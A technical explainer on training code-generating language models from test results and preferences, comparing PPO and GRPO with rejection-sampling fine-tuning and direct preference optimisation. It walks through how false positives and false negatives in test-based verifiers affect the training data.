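# Training code models on feedback without reinforcement learning, by rejection-sampling fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation

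## Feedback, rewards and the reinforcement-learning baseline

A large language model writes a program by continuing a text that describes the task, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It first learns from large collections of existing code, and developers then train it further on narrower data. Programs suit this further training unusually well because a computer can run them. Feedback on the model's own programs can come from a set of tests, which a program passes or fails, or from a human or machine judge that prefers one program to another.

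Reinforcement learning (RL) is the best-known way to turn such feedback into a better model. Each of the model's attempts receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-reward attempts more likely. Two simpler methods use the same feedback. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of attempts, one better and one worse. Both are easiest to understand by comparison with the RL algorithms they replace.

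### One problem, from prompt to test results

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, to measure OpenAI's Codex model. One problem asks for a function that takes a list of whole numbers and adds up the odd ones in even positions, counting from zero. The prompt gives three examples: [5, 8, 7, 1] should return 12, [3, 3, 3, 3, 3] should return 9, and [30, 13, 24, 321] should return 0.

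Call the prompt $x$ and a program $y$, made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. At each position the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the probability of the whole program is the product:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This distribution over responses is the policy, and $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. To sample a response, the model draws one token at a time, so the same prompt can yield different programs.

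Suppose four tries give four programs. The first is correct. The second adds up every element in the even positions without checking whether it is odd. The third reads past the end of the list and crashes, and the fourth has a missing bracket and never runs. A verifier, here a script that runs each program on test inputs and compares the outputs with the expected ones, accepts only the first program. The second returns the correct 12 and 9 on the first two examples and fails only on the third, where it returns 54 instead of 0. A verifier with just the first two tests would have accepted it. A wrong program that the verifier accepts is called a false positive. HumanEval has 7.7 tests per problem on average.

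The largest Codex model passed this problem with probability 0.17 on a single try. The usual score for a whole benchmark is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled programs passes. Drawing exactly $k$ programs per problem gives a noisy estimate, so Chen and colleagues drew $n = 200$, counted the number $c$ that passed, and computed

$$\text{pass@}k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{problems}}\left[\,1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\,\right]$$

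The fraction is the chance that $k$ programs picked from the $n$ all fail. If 34 of 200 samples pass, pass@1 for that problem is 0.17 and pass@10 is about 0.85. Across HumanEval, Codex scored 28.8% with one sample per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. HumanEval is no longer a useful test of strong models, which have success rates above 95% according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), a survey of the field. The gap between one try and many still matters for training, because it means that the model can already produce correct programs, though not reliably, and a verifier can pick them out.

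The simplest way to make a correct program more likely is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Given an example response $y^\ast$, SFT adjusts $\theta$ to reduce $-\log \pi_\theta(y^\ast \mid x)$, which means raising the probability of each of its tokens in turn. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex on correctly implemented standalone functions, its single-sample score rose from 28.8% to 37.7%. However, SFT needs correct programs to copy and makes no use of incorrect ones. It also weights every token equally, even though the forgetful program above differs from a correct one by a single condition.

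### Expected reward with a leash

RL replaces the example to copy with a score to raise. PPO (proximal policy optimisation, the RL algorithm that long served as the standard for language models) and DPO both start from the objective that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state as

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\, r(x, y) \,\right] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

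Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training prompts, and $r(x,y)$ is the reward for answering prompt $x$ with program $y$, for example 1 if the verifier accepts the program and 0 if not. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over prompts and over programs sampled from the current policy. With this reward, the first term is the policy's pass@1 on the training problems.

The second term penalises the policy for diverging from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, a frozen copy of the model as it stood before this stage, usually after SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x))$ over programs sampled from the policy. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as they diverge. The coefficient $\beta$ scales the penalty. With $\beta$ at 0.04, a program that has become twice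 as likely as it was under the reference model incurs a penalty of $0.04 \times \log 2$, or about 0.03, compared with a reward of 1 for passing.

Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. First, their $r$ comes from a reward model trained on human preferences, which is reliable only on text similar to its training data, and the penalty keeps the policy close to such text. Second, the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single high-reward answer. The first reason seems weaker when the reward comes from running tests, because a test does not lose accuracy as the policy drifts. But incorrect programs can still pass tests that cover too few cases, and a policy that drifts far has more chances to produce such programs.

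A test run is not differentiable, so the optimiser cannot work out directly from the reward which token to change. Policy-gradient methods instead sample programs, score them, and raise the log-probability of each in proportion to its reward. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo et al., 2026) traces the development from this basic method, known as REINFORCE, to PPO and later methods. It explains that REINFORCE gives every token in a response the same credit and produces very noisy gradient estimates.

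### One step of PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced PPO in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* and tested it on simulated robots and Atari games. At the start of a PPO step for a code model, the trainer stores the current policy as $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ and samples programs from it for a batch of prompts.

The verifier then scores each finished program by running it, and the reward is applied at the last token. At this stage, the usual implementation also subtracts the KL penalty at each token.

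Next the trainer estimates an advantage for each token, meaning how much better things turned out than expected. A second network, the critic, supplies the expectation. It reads the prompt and the program so far and predicts the reward to come, $V(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is that partial text. At the start of the odd-numbers problem a good critic would predict 0.17, ignoring the KL penalty, so a program that passes did 0.83 better than expected and one that fails did 0.17 worse. To place the credit more finely, PPO typically looks at how the prediction moves from one token to the next:

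$$\delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t), \qquad \hat{A}_t = \delta_t + (\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The discount $\gamma$ shrinks later rewards. With $\lambda$ set to 0, the estimate relies entirely on the critic's next prediction, so it is steady but may be biased. Raising $\lambda$ to 1 uses the actual outcome instead, which removes the bias but makes the estimate noisy again.

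The update comes last. Let $\rho_t$ be the probability of token $t$ under the policy now in training divided by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(\rho_t \hat{A}_t,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_t\right)$$

with $\varepsilon$ around 0.2. If a token with positive advantage had probability 0.30, the objective stops rewarding any increase past 0.36. If the advantage was negative, it stops rewarding any decrease below 0.24. The minimum makes the clip one-sided, so that it cancels the gain from moving too far in the right direction but never hides the loss from moving in the wrong one. The trainer makes several passes over the batch, fits the critic to the observed rewards alongside, and then samples a fresh batch from the updated policy.

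Clipping makes those repeated passes safe. Schulman and colleagues tested it on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling scores so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1. The average score was 0.82 with clipping at $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a penalty.

### Early reinforcement learning on unit tests

Rewards from execution are older than large code models. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (2023) lists Seq2SQL, a 2017 system that learned to write database queries from the results of running them. *Automatic Unit Test Data Generation and Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Code Synthesis* (2023) describes CompCoder, which rewarded code for compiling, and then CodeRL, which rewarded it for passing tests.

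*CodeRL* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gave a program a reward of +1 for passing every test, −0.3 for failing a test, −0.6 for crashing and −1 for not compiling. Each of the four programs above would earn a different one of these rewards. From each program's reward, *CodeRL* subtracted the reward of the program the model writes when it always picks the most likely token. A smaller critic model, trained to predict which of the four outcomes a program would have, weighted the individual tokens. The full system set a record of 2.69% pass@1 on APPS, a harder collection of problems from coding websites.

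*Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) introduced PPOCoder, which used PPO with a KL penalty and an added reward for matching the structure of a reference program. Neither CodeRL's reward nor PPOCoder's showed where a mistake was. In *RLTF*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) penalised the line that raised the error and gave partial credit for the share of tests passed. They also sampled new programs throughout training, whereas CodeRL had learned from programs collected beforehand. They reported that PPOCoder had not beaten CodeRL on APPS. All three systems needed a critic, a hand-tuned reward scale and an extra term to keep training stable, and RFT and DPO remove the need for most of these.

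### What GRPO removes

RL also became simpler when *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's sampling and clipping but drops the critic. According to the paper, the critic is typically another network about as large as the policy, so it adds memory and compute. It is also hard to train well, because it must predict a value at every token when only the last token receives a reward.

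GRPO gets its expectation from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of $G$ responses, scores them all, and sets the advantage of response $i$ to

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose two of eight programs pass the verifier. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing program gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. Every token in a program gets that program's advantage. The clipped update then works as in PPO, except that the KL penalty goes into the loss instead of the reward.

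This has drawbacks. A correct loop inside a wrong program is penalised as much as the bug, a problem that CodeRL and RLTF had tried to avoid. In their CodeRL ablation, Le and colleagues got worse results when every token had the same reward than when the critic weighted each token. A group of samples also provides no training signal if all its rewards are equal, because the advantages are then zero, even if every response is wrong, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. At a pass rate of 0.17, eight samples all fail about 22% of the time. Another HumanEval problem, undoing a simple string encoding, had a pass rate of 0.005 for Codex, so about 96% of groups of eight would provide no signal.

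GRPO spread anyway, and verifiers help explain why. Liu and colleagues had already noted that unit-test feedback is easy to collect, so scoring a large group of programs takes little compute compared with training a second network. *DeepSeekMath* drew 64 responses per question but still scored them with a learned reward model. Later work often removes the reward model too. *CodeMidas* (2026), for example, trains coding agents with GRPO on test results, with no reward model or learned verifier. According to *G3PO* (2026), GRPO is often seen as having succeeded PPO as the most widely adopted method of its kind. Many variants have followed, and those that *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) reviews change the baseline, the probability ratio or the normalisation but still omit the critic.

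### What "RL-free" means

Rafailov and colleagues called DPO "RL-free", and the label fits RFT in the same loose sense. Neither method has a critic or a policy-gradient loop that samples afresh at every step. GRPO, an RL method, has no critic either, so the loop is what separates RL from RFT and DPO. RFT and DPO often sample from the model too, but they do so before training starts, then train as usual on a fixed file of examples. Versions that work in rounds refresh the file between rounds.

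Not everyone agrees that these methods do without reinforcement learning. Filtered fine-tuning can be read as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing, a connection that *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) explains. DPO optimises the same objective as PPO, as its inventors say, by solving for the best policy analytically and fitting that solution to preference data. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) call it an "offline RL approach" in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, while Shen and colleagues put it outside the policy-gradient family because its loss comes from preference data. *DeepSeekMath* fits SFT, RFT, DPO, PPO and GRPO into one gradient formula, in which they differ in where the responses come from and how heavily each one is weighted.

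Most of this disagreement is about terminology, but the source of the responses makes a measurable difference. *DeepSeekMath* compared RFT on samples from the starting model with an "online" version that used the same correctness filter but sampled from the model as it changed during training. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two mathematics benchmarks, the two versions performed similarly early in training, but the online version did clearly better later, once the model had moved away from its starting point.

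## Turning test results and preferences into training data

To build training data for RFT or DPO, developers collect prompts, sample several programs for each, run and label the programs, remove duplicates, and save the rest as single programs for RFT or pairs for DPO. Most problems in this process involve the labels.

### The shared pipeline

Prompts usually come from programming contests or from a model that writes new problems. For *CodeDPO*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) started with about 100,000 functions from a public code collection. A model identified the programming concepts in the code and wrote new tasks based on them. The team also removed tasks that closely resembled benchmark problems, because training on test questions makes a model's score on them unreliable.

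Next, a model writes several programs per prompt, which need to differ because duplicates add no information. CodeDPO samples 15 programs per prompt at a temperature of 1.5, which raises the chance of picking unlikely tokens. Each program then runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limits on time, memory and network access, because generated code may loop forever or delete files.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at the odd-numbers problem, and the verifier runs only the three examples in the prompt:

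| Program | What it does | Verdict | In truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adds the odd numbers in even positions | pass | correct |
| B | Same as A, with other variable names | pass | correct |
| C | Takes every second number, then adds the odd ones | pass | correct |
| D | Adds all even positions if the first number is odd, otherwise returns 0 | pass | wrong |
| E | Forgets to check for odd numbers | fail | wrong |
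| F | Same as E, with other variable names | fail | wrong |
| G | Looks at odd positions instead of even ones | fail | wrong |
| H | Reads past the end of the list and crashes | fail | wrong |
| I | Has a missing bracket | fail | wrong |
| J | Works, but an overloaded sandbox stops it at the time limit | fail | correct |

B repeats A and F repeats E, so deduplication leaves three passing programs (A, C and D) and five failing ones (E, G, H, I and J). The RFT set contains only the passing programs, each paired with the prompt. Developers often also cap the number of programs per prompt so that easy prompts do not make up most of the set.

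DPO needs pairs of one passing and one failing program. Three passing and five failing programs allow 15 pairs, but some are more useful than others. Preferring A to E isolates the forgotten condition, whereas preferring A to I mostly teaches the model to close brackets. Developers therefore tend to select a few pairs per prompt. If all ten attempts had passed, the prompt would still have supplied RFT examples but no pairs.

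Two of the labels are wrong. D is a false positive, and J is a false negative, meaning a correct program that the verifier rejects. In the RFT set, one program in three is wrong, and J is missing. The errors affect a larger share of the pairs, because a pair is sound only if both of its labels are correct. Only 8 of the 15 pairs rank a correct program above a wrong one. Four rank D above another wrong program, two rank a correct program above J, which is equally good, and one ranks D above J, which reverses the correct order.

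### Writing tests when none exist

Contest sites keep most of their tests private, as He, Choi and colleagues (2025) found when they built *HARDTESTGEN*, a system for generating tests. The cheapest substitute is to have a model write them. In *Verification Limits Code LLM Training*, Gureja, Tommasone and colleagues (2025) had programmers check the model-written tests for 300 Python samples. Only 21% of the tests were both correct and complete, and another 53.6% were correct but missed cases. The generated tests also wrongly rejected some programs. Of the programs that failed them, 49% passed tests that junior programmers wrote for the same problems.

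Fine-tuning on programs that passed the generated tests gave an average pass@1 about 3 points higher when the test-writing model also saw a candidate solution and a first draft of the tests, and was told to target edge cases. Requiring a program to pass two generated tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. Each extra test is another chance to reject a correct program, and the filter removed a disproportionate share of hard problems.

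Gureja and colleagues therefore tried accepting programs that failed some tests. Pass thresholds of 60% to 80% generally gave better models than a threshold of 100%, but the benefit depended on good tests. On one difficult benchmark, a 70% threshold raised the score by a point with the more detailed tests and lowered it by half a point with the simplest ones.

Problems that come with known correct solutions allow a more reliable method. In *HARDTESTGEN*, a model writes small programs that generate test inputs, and up to eight human-written solutions compute the expected outputs. The system accepts those outputs if two solutions agree on more than 90% of the inputs. Some inputs are designed to catch slow programs. For example, one problem asks for the total distance from every node of a tree to its root. A naive program that walks each path separately would pass random tests, because random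 trees are shallow, but it is very slow on a tree that forms one long chain.

He and colleagues measure tests by precision, the share of accepted programs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct programs that the tests accept. On programs from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, average precision rose from 61% with the tests in TACO, an existing problem collection, to 79% with the new tests, and recall rose from 79% to 92%. Precision was lower at the highest difficulty levels, at 18% with TACO's tests and 56% with the new ones.

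### Letting programs and tests grade each other

Without known solutions, a developer has a pile of doubtful programs and a pile of doubtful tests. CodeDPO scores both piles together, on the assumption that a good program passes good tests and a good test is one that good programs pass. Let $L_{ij}$ be 1 if program $i$ passes test $j$ and 0 otherwise. Every program score $C_i$ and test score $T_j$ starts at 1, and each round updates first the tests and then the programs:

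$$T_j \leftarrow (1-d)\,T_j + d\sum_i L_{ij}\,C_i, \qquad C_i \leftarrow (1-d)\,C_i + d\sum_j L_{ij}\,T_j$$

The constant $d$ sets how much each round counts. The paper's small example uses $d = 0.5$, three programs and three tests. Program 1 passes tests 1 and 2, program 2 passes only test 1, and program 3 passes only test 3. Two programs pass test 1, so its score rises to 1.5 while the other tests stay at 1. Program 1 then scores $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times (1.5 + 1) = 1.75$, program 2 scores 1.25, and program 3 stays at 1. After a second round the programs score 2.69, 1.75 and 1. The real system uses $d = 0.85$ and ten rounds, then pairs a high-scoring program with a low-scoring one and discards pairs whose scores are close. A test that every program passes adds the same amount to every score, so it does not change the order.

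This is a weighted vote, and it can go wrong if most of the programs and tests are based on the same misreading of the problem. On HumanEval, which has real tests to check the ranking against, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.86 with true accuracy, compared with 0.77 for counting passed tests and 0.61 for requiring a program to pass them all.

The method of ranking programs also affected training results. A 1.3-billion-parameter model that began at 31.5% on HumanEval reached 42.1% with CodeDPO's pairs, 37.2% with pairs ranked by the number of passed tests, and 34.8% with pairs of one program that passed every test and one that did not. Random pairs lowered its score to 21.3%. However, SFT on only the top-ranked programs reached 39.0%, so most of the gain did not require pairs. A different model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2, wrote all the programs and tests, so the pairs were off-policy and part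 of the gain may come from imitating that model.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DSTC*, had the model in training write its own programs and tests, and built each pair in four steps:

1. The chosen program is the one that passes the most tests.
2. The chosen test is the hardest one that this program passes, meaning the one that the fewest programs pass.
3. The rejected test is the easiest one that at least one program fails.
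4. The rejected program is the one that passes the fewest tests overall, among those that fail the rejected test.

Each response in the pair then contains the program, a sentence stating that the code should satisfy the assertions below, and the test. Because the test is included, the label records whether the program and test run together without error, as they do in the chosen response but not in the rejected one. This is certain even if the model's own test is wrong about the problem.

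In 37% of DSTC's pairs, the chosen program passed tests from a much larger model and the rejected one failed them, compared with 26% of ordinary pairs. In the other 63% of DSTC's pairs, both programs passed, both failed, or only the rejected one passed. DSTC still raised a 15-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score from 72.0% to 74.4%, a gain of four problems out of 164, whereas DPO on ordinary pairs lowered it to 70.1%. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, DPO on ordinary pairs did slightly better than DSTC (76.9% against 76.4%).

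Zhang, Cheng and Hu (2026), in *Self-Improving Code Generation via Semantic Entropy and Behavioral Consensus*, dispense with expected outputs altogether. Their method, ConSelf, needs only test inputs. For each problem the model writes three observations about it and five programs based on each observation. ConSelf runs the 15 programs on the inputs and groups those that behave identically. If a share $q_k$ of the programs that run falls in group $k$, the semantic entropy of the problem is

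$$H = -\sum_k q_k \log q_k$$

The entropy is 0 if fifteen programs all behave the same way, 0.64 if they split into groups of ten and five, and 2.71 if they all behave differently. ConSelf drops problems with zero entropy, because they offer no contrast, and problems with high entropy, because the model is probably guessing.

For each remaining problem, ConSelf gives every program a consensus score, which is the share of valid outputs that match the program's own on each input, averaged over the inputs. The program with the highest score becomes the chosen response, and up to three lower-scoring programs, preferably ones that do not crash, become the rejected responses. ConSelf multiplies each pair's DPO loss by the chosen program's score, so doubtful pairs count for less.

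ConSelf improved three models of about 7 billion parameters by 2.7% to 4.0% relative to their starting scores. With the same kind of data but no entropy filter or weights, SFT on the consensus winners lowered all three models' scores by 2.3% to 6.8%, and DPO lowered two of them by just over 2%. For one model the filter cut the data from 46,734 pairs to 6,372, so choosing which problems to learn from seems to matter more than having many of them. However, if ten of the 15 programs share a bug, the vote picks their wrong answer and the filter cannot catch it.

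### What each kind of error does to training

False positives come mainly from tests that cover too little. False negatives have more varied causes. A correct program may exceed the time limit because it is slow or because the machine is busy. A flaky test gives different results on the same code, for instance because it depends on the network or on timing. A test may also require a detail that is not in the prompt.

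Only some of these errors are random. In the RL experiments of *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), random errors in up to 15% of test results did little harm to the code models trained on them. The errors were redrawn each time a prompt was used, so they tended to average out. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) objects that the gaps in real test suites persist. The three example tests above, for instance, will accept program D every time. RFT and DPO have less protection even against random errors, because the file stores each verdict once and every pass over the data repeats it.

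In RFT, a false positive trains the model to imitate a wrong program. A false negative removes a correct program from the training data, which does little harm if the prompt has others but is serious if it was the only correct program for a hard prompt.

For DPO, a false positive can end up as the chosen program, and a false negative can end up as the rejected one. Training then pushes down the probability of correct code, which RFT never does directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that standard DPO treats every label as true and can overfit to mistakes, and describes a corrected loss. If $\mathcal{L}(a, b)$ is the DPO loss for preferring $a$ to $b$, and a share $\epsilon$ of the pairs are reversed, the corrected loss for chosen program $y_w$ and rejected program $y_l$ is

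$$\frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1 - 2\epsilon}$$

The correction suits human annotators who occasionally pick the wrong answer. It fits test errors less well because it assumes that every pair is equally likely to be reversed. Of the 15 pairs in the ten-program example, only one was reversed, and six others compared two correct programs or two wrong ones, which the formula does not cover.

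He and colleagues directly tested how labels affect RFT. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on its own answers to about 5,000 problems, using either a passing answer, a failing answer or a random one for each problem. On 105 test problems, pass@10 rose from 56.2% to 60.0% with passing answers and fell to 54.9% with failing ones. Pass@1 fell in all three versions, from 38.5% to 36.0% with passing answers, 34.0% with failing ones and 32.8% with random ones. Random answers did worse than failing ones, which is odd but may be noise with so few test problems.

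### A strict filter against a lenient one

A larger experiment from July 2026 isolates the effect of the filter. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model to write complete small games for the Godot game engine from a one-paragraph brief. They first fine-tuned it on 111 reference projects, called gold projects, and then had it write eight candidates for each of the same 111 briefs, or 888 candidates in all.

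Their strict filter accepts a project only if the engine launches it with no parsing, loading or resource errors. It accepted 73 candidates, and 67 remained after the team removed duplicates and kept at most two per brief. A lenient build-only filter, which opens the project and quits, ignoring parsing errors, accepted 887. The team then retrained the model on the gold projects plus 67 more, changing only where the 67 came from. They scored each model by the share of its new games that launched cleanly, using 25 briefs for types of game absent from training.

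| Added to the gold projects | Clean launches |
|---|---|
| Nothing (starting model) | 8.8% |
| 67 projects that passed the strict filter | 13.6% |
| 67 projects that passed the build-only filter | 8.6% |
| 67 duplicated gold projects | 5.6% |

Of the 67 build-only projects, 54 failed the strict check, and training on them did not improve the model. Duplicating gold projects made the model worse, so the gain from the strict filter did not come from extra repetition. The same check served as both filter and score, and a clean launch does not show that a game follows its brief. But according to an AI judge not used in training, the number of games that both launched and followed the brief rose from 5.0 to 7.4 per 100 after the strict round.

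Zhou and colleagues then moved to APPS problems and a 4-billion-parameter model, where they could set the precision of the data exactly. With 1,300 sampled programs in every training set, pass@1 rose by 7.4 points when all of them passed the tests, 3.6 points when half did and 1.9 points when a quarter did. The gain was close to proportional to precision. These experiments counted a program as correct if it passed the APPS tests, but He and colleagues estimate that 60% of the programs that pass those tests are wrong.

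Including wrong programs in the training data hurt RFT much more than leaving out correct ones. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered pass@1 by 1.6 points. Hiding three quarters of the correct programs changed it by 0.03 points, well within the margin of error. However, the experiment kept the number of examples per problem constant, so no problem dropped out of the training set.

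Gureja and colleagues found that looser thresholds help, while Zhou and colleagues got better results from a strict filter (25.5%) than from programs that passed at least half the tests but not all (22.5%). The results probably differ because Gureja and colleagues used generated tests, which are often wrong themselves, and their strict filters removed hard problems.

With GRPO in place of RFT, false negatives became the more harmful error during training. The team made the verifier produce either false positives or false negatives, at a rate of 25%, and scored the model's training samples with the uncorrupted verifier. The average reward was 0.70 with no errors, 0.63 with false positives and 0.61 with false negatives. Scores on new problems were also lower with false negatives than with false positives, but the difference was too uncertain to be conclusive.

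This happens because a group of eight correct programs normally gives GRPO no signal, but one false negative makes it treat a correct program as worse than the other seven. DPO should have the same problem, because the same error creates seven spurious preference pairs for a prompt that should have none. This is an inference from how the loss works, as the experiment did not include DPO.

### Wrong labels in real software tasks

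Requests to change real software often don't specify exactly which outputs are correct, as contest problems do, so tests can more easily reject good work. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, November 2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks from GitHub. Each task consists of a code repository and an issue, which is a written bug report or request. The model's patch (its proposed change to the code) earns a reward if it passes hidden tests.

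Two AI models compared every assertion in the tests that decide whether a fix passes with the issue. A suspected error counted only if the tests rejected an actual alternative fix that followed the issue. By this standard, 55% of the 2,001 tasks had tests that reject correct fixes. When two authors checked 45 suspect assertions without seeing the verdicts, both agreed on 33. Tasks that looked hard were often just mislabelled. In the sample of original tasks for training, the tests rejected correct fixes in 74% of the tasks that a 9-billion-parameter model never solved in eight tries, compared with 20% of those it sometimes solved. False positives were also common. About 26% of the distinct patches that passed were wrong, and the team confirmed each error by running a counterexample.

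The study then trained the 9-billion-parameter model with GRPO, so its results bear on RFT and DPO only indirectly. Each training set had 512 tasks, and the scores are averages of three runs on held-out tasks from two benchmarks of real software issues:

| Training set | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 57.2% | 53.8% |
| Original tasks | 60.2% | 53.5% |
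| Original tasks, with never-solved ones replaced | 61.3% | 51.4% |
| Audited tasks | 62.6% | 56.2% |
| Audited tasks with extra tests against false positives | 62.6% | 57.3% |

Training on audited tasks beat training on the original ones by 2.4 and 2.7 points. Replacing only the tasks that the model never solved, a common shortcut, did not produce the same gain. Those tasks rarely give GRPO any signal, and the shortcut keeps the faulty tasks that the model sometimes solves.

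The last row reports an attempt to reduce false positives. Zhang and colleagues turned their counterexamples into new tests for 143 of the 512 audited tasks, and the change in scores was too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak evidence that false positives are harmless, because the new tests caught only about a quarter of them. The benchmarks' own tests also accept some wrong patches, so the scores could not show whether the model had learned to write fewer of these.

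An RFT set built from the audited tasks would still contain roughly one wrong patch in four. If the proportional rule from the APPS experiment also held for such tasks, these patches would remove about a quarter of the possible gain. DPO would also be affected by wrongly rejected patches, especially on the original tasks. One of these tasks, from the data-analysis library pandas, requires a deprecation warning but doesn't give its wording, and the hidden test accepts only the original developers' exact sentence. In one group of eight attempts, every patch added a warning and two passed. Four of the other six failed only because of the wording, and DPO would have trained the model against all four.

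## Rejection-sampling fine-tuning

In each round of RFT, the current model writes several programs for each prompt, the verifier discards those that fail, and the developer removes duplicates and runs SFT on the rest. The developer can stop there or start another round with the new model.

Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, traces the method back to STaR (2022), in which a model wrote out its reasoning for each question and trained on the reasoning that led to a correct answer. Yuan and colleagues introduced RFT in 2023 for mathematics problems, adding correct solutions sampled from fine-tuned models to an existing training set. At every iteration, RAFT (reward-ranked fine-tuning, 2023) draws new samples from the current model and keeps those with the highest reward, or those that pass if the verifier is pass-or-fail. ReST-EM (2024) repeats the sampling, filtering and fine-tuning a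 few times. The "EM" stands for expectation maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between filling in missing data, here the correct solutions, and refitting the model to them.

BOND (best-of-N distillation, 2024) instead trains the model so that a single sample is as good as the best of $N$ samples from the original model. With a perfect pass-or-fail verifier, a model with pass rate $p$ would reach a pass rate of $1-(1-p)^N$, which is the original model's pass@N. Codex's pass rate of 0.17 on the odd-numbers problem would become 0.53 with $N = 4$.

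### Why copying correct samples is a policy gradient

RFT looks like plain imitation, but its first step is also a step of REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show why. Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if program $y$ passes and 0 if it fails. The pass rate on prompt $x$ is the total probability of all passing programs:

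$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

To raise the pass rate, training needs its gradient. Since $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta = \nabla_\theta \pi_\theta / \pi_\theta$, this gradient is an average over the model's own samples:

$$\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x) = \sum_y r(x,y)\,\pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\right]$$

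With $M$ samples, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r(x,y_i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Failing programs have a reward of 0, so they contribute nothing to the gradient. What remains is the sum of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ over the passing programs, and SFT on those programs moves the model in the same direction. The two updates differ only by a constant factor, which adjusting the learning rate can offset.

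This holds only while the samples come from the current model. After the first update the samples are slightly out of date, and RFT usually continues for many more steps. Chaudhry's single-round experiments ran for between 1,664 and 6,920 steps on samples from the starting model.

The update also has no baseline. When all the samples for a prompt pass, GRPO gets no training signal from them, but RFT still trains on every one. If a model already solves a prompt every time, in many different ways, its pass rate cannot rise and the expected gradient is zero, but training on any particular handful of samples still changes the model. SFT makes the sampled programs more likely and equally correct programs that were not sampled less likely. Over many steps on a fixed file, this can narrow the range of programs the model writes.

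### The effect of equal weight per prompt

The derivation above gives every correct program the same weight, so a prompt with more correct programs counts for more. A developer can instead average over the correct programs for each prompt first, which gives each solved prompt the same weight. This changes the objective. Dividing the gradient of the pass rate by the pass rate gives

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \;\middle|\; r(x,y) = 1\,\right]$$

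The right-hand side is the average over correct programs only, so training now raises the logarithm of the pass rate. Going from 0.02 to 0.04 raises the logarithm as much as going from 0.45 to 0.9.

With a limited number of samples, a prompt may have no correct program at all, and then it contributes nothing. As *ANCORA* (2026) notes, the expected gradient is therefore smaller than the ideal one by a factor equal to the chance of at least one success:

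$$\left[\,1 - (1-p_\theta(x))^M\,\right]\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{M}\frac{1}{k}\,\nabla_\theta\,\text{pass@}k(x)$$

The right-hand side comes from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which shows that weighting prompts equally raises a mixture of pass@1 through pass@M, whereas weighting programs equally raises only pass@1.

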